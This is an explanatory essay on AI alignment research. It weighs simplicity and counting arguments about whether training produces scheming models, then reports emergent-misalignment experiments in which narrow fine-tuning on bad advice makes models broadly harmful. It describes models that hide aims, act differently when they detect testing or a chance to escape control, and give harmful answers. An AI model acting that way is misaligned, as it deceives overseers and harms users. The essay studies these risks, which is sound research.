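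- **Prominence in training:** If concepts that matter in training are easier to adopt as aims, this also favours the intended aim.

Carlsmith adds that a bias towards simplicity may help a network predict the world because real patterns tend to be simple. This reason does not apply to aims, because there is usually no true aim for the network to discover. He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler aims than other models, but the difference may be very small.

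### Counting possible aims

A related argument is based on the number of aims rather than their length. Many different aims would lead a model to scheme, while only a few would lead it to do what the designers want for its own sake. So, according to this argument, we should expect a schemer if we have no other information.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are wrong on most new pairs, yet the network learned to solve new problems.

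Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, deliberately trained networks to do this. Many of these networks had weights close to those that ordinary training found. The ordinary network was 98.5 per cent accurate on new examples, while the deliberately bad networks were below 53 per cent, with 50 per cent expected by chance. Gradient descent evidently does not sample at random from the functions that fit the training data.

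Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability if we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it does not happen", every event gets a 50 per cent chance.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a classic puzzle to argue that "a random aim" is ambiguous in the same way as "a random line". The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is one third if we choose the line's endpoints at random, one half if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and one quarter if we choose the line's midpoint at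 random within the circle.

One reply is that we should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Suppose all programs are 100 bits long, and one function needs 40 of those bits while another needs 90. The remaining bits can take any values, so 2⁶⁰ programs compute the first function and 2¹⁰ compute the second. Counting this way favours the simple function and no longer implies that networks will fail to generalise.

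The counting and simplicity arguments then lead to the same conclusion about aims. In the earlier example, a model with the intended aim needs one particular 20-bit number. If almost any of the million concepts would do as a schemer's aim, its 20 bits can take almost any value. Schemers therefore outnumber models with the intended aim by about a million to one, which is the 20-bit advantage expressed as a ratio. A participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay called the two arguments "two sides of the same coin".

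This reply answers the comparison with overfitting, but it depends on the assumptions that the code has a separate place for the aim and that training weights models by the length of their code. Belrose and Pope dispute both. They think that describing a model as having an aim only summarises its behaviour, and that training usually produces many habits suited to particular situations rather than a general planner with an interchangeable aim. Belrose also expects the simplicity that networks favour to have nothing to do with Kolmogorov complexity, but the experiments on networks with random weights don't support so strong a claim.

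In his reply to the essay, Carlsmith argued that before seeing any evidence about training, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial probability, so it is also reasonable to take schemers seriously. He thought the success of neural networks shows that training has some helpful bias, but that we would have to identify that bias and show that it works against schemers before concluding that training avoids them.

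Belrose and Pope suggest that neural networks' bias towards smooth functions works against scheming. A schemer has to change its behaviour suddenly when subtle clues indicate that it can escape control, whereas networks tend to learn functions that change gradually. But smoothness depends on how the input is encoded. If a model represents "I am being tested" as a strong signal in its activations, a change in behaviour that looks sudden to people may be gradual in terms of that signal.

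An experiment with a simple video game supports a more optimistic view of intended aims. The network was meant to get a coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the network learned to go right instead. Placing the coin randomly in a few per cent of the training games was enough to correct this. The intended aim was apparently simple enough to learn once the data distinguished it from the shortcut. But this network could not scheme, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a model that could.

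### Harmful advice in one field

Nobody has measured the aims of the models these arguments describe. The closest available measurement concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow field makes it behave harmfully in many others. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident after fine-tuning models to write insecure code.

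In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) used the phenomenon to study inductive bias. Their datasets contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. One medical answer says that starting to exercise disqualifies someone from donating blood. A model trained on such answers may praise Hitler or discuss taking over the world. In a preregistered survey, experts failed to predict this result.

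In the team's earlier research update on these experiments, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. Adding good advice from other fields did not easily stop the misalignment from spreading to general questions, and it still spread when only one sixth of the examples were bad. It stopped spreading with one bad example to twelve good ones, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

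To obtain a model that was harmful only in medicine, the researchers added a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5. The divergence is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

and it would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. The researchers applied the penalty to questions from other fields while training on bad medical advice as before. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65 per cent of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones.

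The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker penalty, a model could appear harmful only in medicine but become broadly harmful when the researchers scaled up the changes to its weights, because it had learned the general behaviour too weakly for it to show before.

### Which solution costs less

The researchers compared the general and narrow solutions using three small additions to a 48-layer model, leaving its original weights unchanged. One was a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations in layer 24. The other two were *adapters*, small sets of extra weights in the same layer, with ranks of 1 and 32. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

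To measure efficiency, they multiplied each addition by different factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data. The lowest loss usually occurred at a smaller weight norm for the general solution than for the narrow one, and the general solution's lowest loss was also lower. To measure stability, they mixed noise into the added weights:

new weights = √(1 − ε²) × old weights + ε × noise

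The noise is at right angles to the old weights. With ε = 0.6, for instance, the new weights are 0.8 times the old weights plus 0.6 times the noise, which keeps the norm unchanged if the noise has the same norm as the old weights. At every noise level, loss rose more for the narrow solution.

| | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
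| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Lowest loss on the training data | Lower | Higher |
| Weight norm at the lowest loss | Usually smaller | Usually larger |
| Rise in loss when noise is added | Smaller | Larger |
| KL divergence from the original model | About twice as large | About half as large |

They also continued training narrow models without the penalty. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to the general solution, so the narrow solution was not stable under ordinary training. Repeating a very small number of examples many times also produced narrow models, with about 4 examples for the rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for the rank-32 adapter. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all their misaligned answers were in Mandarin.

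To a person, "give bad medical advice" looks like the smaller change because it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. It is also smaller when measured by KL divergence, since the narrow model's answers stay closer to the original model's. But the general solution is the smaller change when measured by the size of the added weights, and it fits the data better.

The rule that is simpler for the network, "be harmful", is also shorter than "be harmful if the question is about medicine", provided that harmfulness is already available as a single concept. Pretraining seems to have made it one. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets arrived at the same direction in their activations, and that this direction had more influence on ordinary pretraining text than the direction for the narrow rule did. So someone using a measure of program length that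 takes the pretrained network as given might have predicted the result that surprised the experts.

### Why a condition might be expensive

The team suggests that the narrow solution is costly because it has to recognise medical questions, and any failure to do so increases the loss sharply. In an invented example, the general solution gives every harmful answer in the training data a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit per answer. The narrow solution gives 95 per cent of them a probability of 0.6, but it mistakes the other 5 per cent for non-medical questions and gives those harmful answers a probability of only 0.001. Its average cost is

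0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 9.97 = 1.20 bits

so it has the higher loss although it does better on most questions. The general solution never makes this mistake, because it doesn't check the subject.

An objection is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. If a model was unsure, it could treat the question as medical without becoming harmful on questions about history. Another suggestion is that a simple change starts working well earlier in training than a conditional one. A commenter on the results also pointed out that a general change in manner only has to shift the output, but a conditional change has to link the output to a feature of the input. This fits the earlier findings on ease of learning, but the experiments did not measure how much each step contributed.

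In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach other solutions by varying the learning schedule during fine-tuning. They found no strong runs in which the model behaved better in general while fitting the narrow data at least as well. This is consistent with the data and the pretrained model mattering more than the route training takes, though other changes to training might still have a larger effect.

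### How far the harm spreads

Li and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which harmful behaviour spreads to questions that the original model represents similarly to the training examples. They fine-tuned models in 12 combinations of model and dataset and tested them on 822 questions. For each question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the training data. Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers for harmfulness.

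Distance and harmfulness had an average rank correlation of −0.73, so questions further from the training data tended to receive less harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. These figures overstate how well distance predicts the answer to any single question, because they come from averages over groups of up to 20 questions at the best-performing layer. The harmfulness scores were also imperfect, and their correlation with human ratings of 200 answers was 0.60.

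The format of the training data mattered too. When the researchers rewrote advice as computer code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. The direction associated with misalignment also varied between datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 per cent. The single direction that Soligo and colleagues reported may therefore be common to their advice datasets rather than a universal representation of harm.

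Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as the model adopting an evil persona. Li and colleagues argue against this by comparing fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. Across four models, distance had an average correlation of −0.75 with harmfulness after fine-tuning but only −0.08 after the instruction. However, the results varied widely between models. In Olmo-3.1, the correlation was about the same in both cases (−0.65 and −0.66), and in Gemma 3 the instruction produced a strong correlation in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning and instructions therefore often have different effects, but a persona could still play some part, since fine-tuning might strengthen it more in some contexts than in others.

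The distance explanation is also compatible with the efficiency measurements, since efficiency could explain why harm spreads beyond medicine, while distance predicts how strongly it affects each question. The pattern resembles the spillover in linearised networks, where correcting the output for one input also changes the output for similar inputs. But distance did not predict how harmfulness changed when Li and colleagues added random symbols to a question or reworded it. A direction they fitted to the harmfulness scores predicted these changes better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75.

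How general the solution appears also depends on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, but cites evidence that the measured amount changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with different judges or thresholds. Some apparent misalignment may also be a general loss of ability. The cause of the broad generalisation remains disputed.

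### Whether good behaviour could be cheap too

The efficiency argument isn't specific to harmful behaviour. If a model can learn a broad change more efficiently than a narrow one, training on a few kinds of good behaviour might also make it better in general. "Be honest" is shorter than "be honest about medicine", and pretraining on human text should also give the model a concept of honesty.

The existing evidence is weaker than this symmetry suggests. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples at first seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately, but differences in the length of the training answers explained much of this effect. With lengths matched, the models could again become misaligned and then realigned repeatedly. So training can restore good behaviour, but these results do not show that doing so takes especially little training or that the change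 lasts especially well. The earlier mixtures of good and bad advice are also discouraging, because the harm spread even when five sixths of the examples were good.

A direct test would be to fine-tune a broadly harmful model on good medical advice. Researchers could compare a solution that improves only the medical answers with one that improves the model's behaviour in general, using the same measurements of loss, weight norm and stability under noise. If the general solution did better on all three, broadly good behaviour would be simple in the same sense as broadly harmful behaviour.

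Even then, the simple concept might not be the one the designers intended. Good medical advice is true, helpful and likely to win people's approval, and a model could learn to aim at any of these. "Say what people approve of" is also a broad rule with no exceptions, so dropping the condition about medicine would simplify it as much as it would simplify the intended rule.
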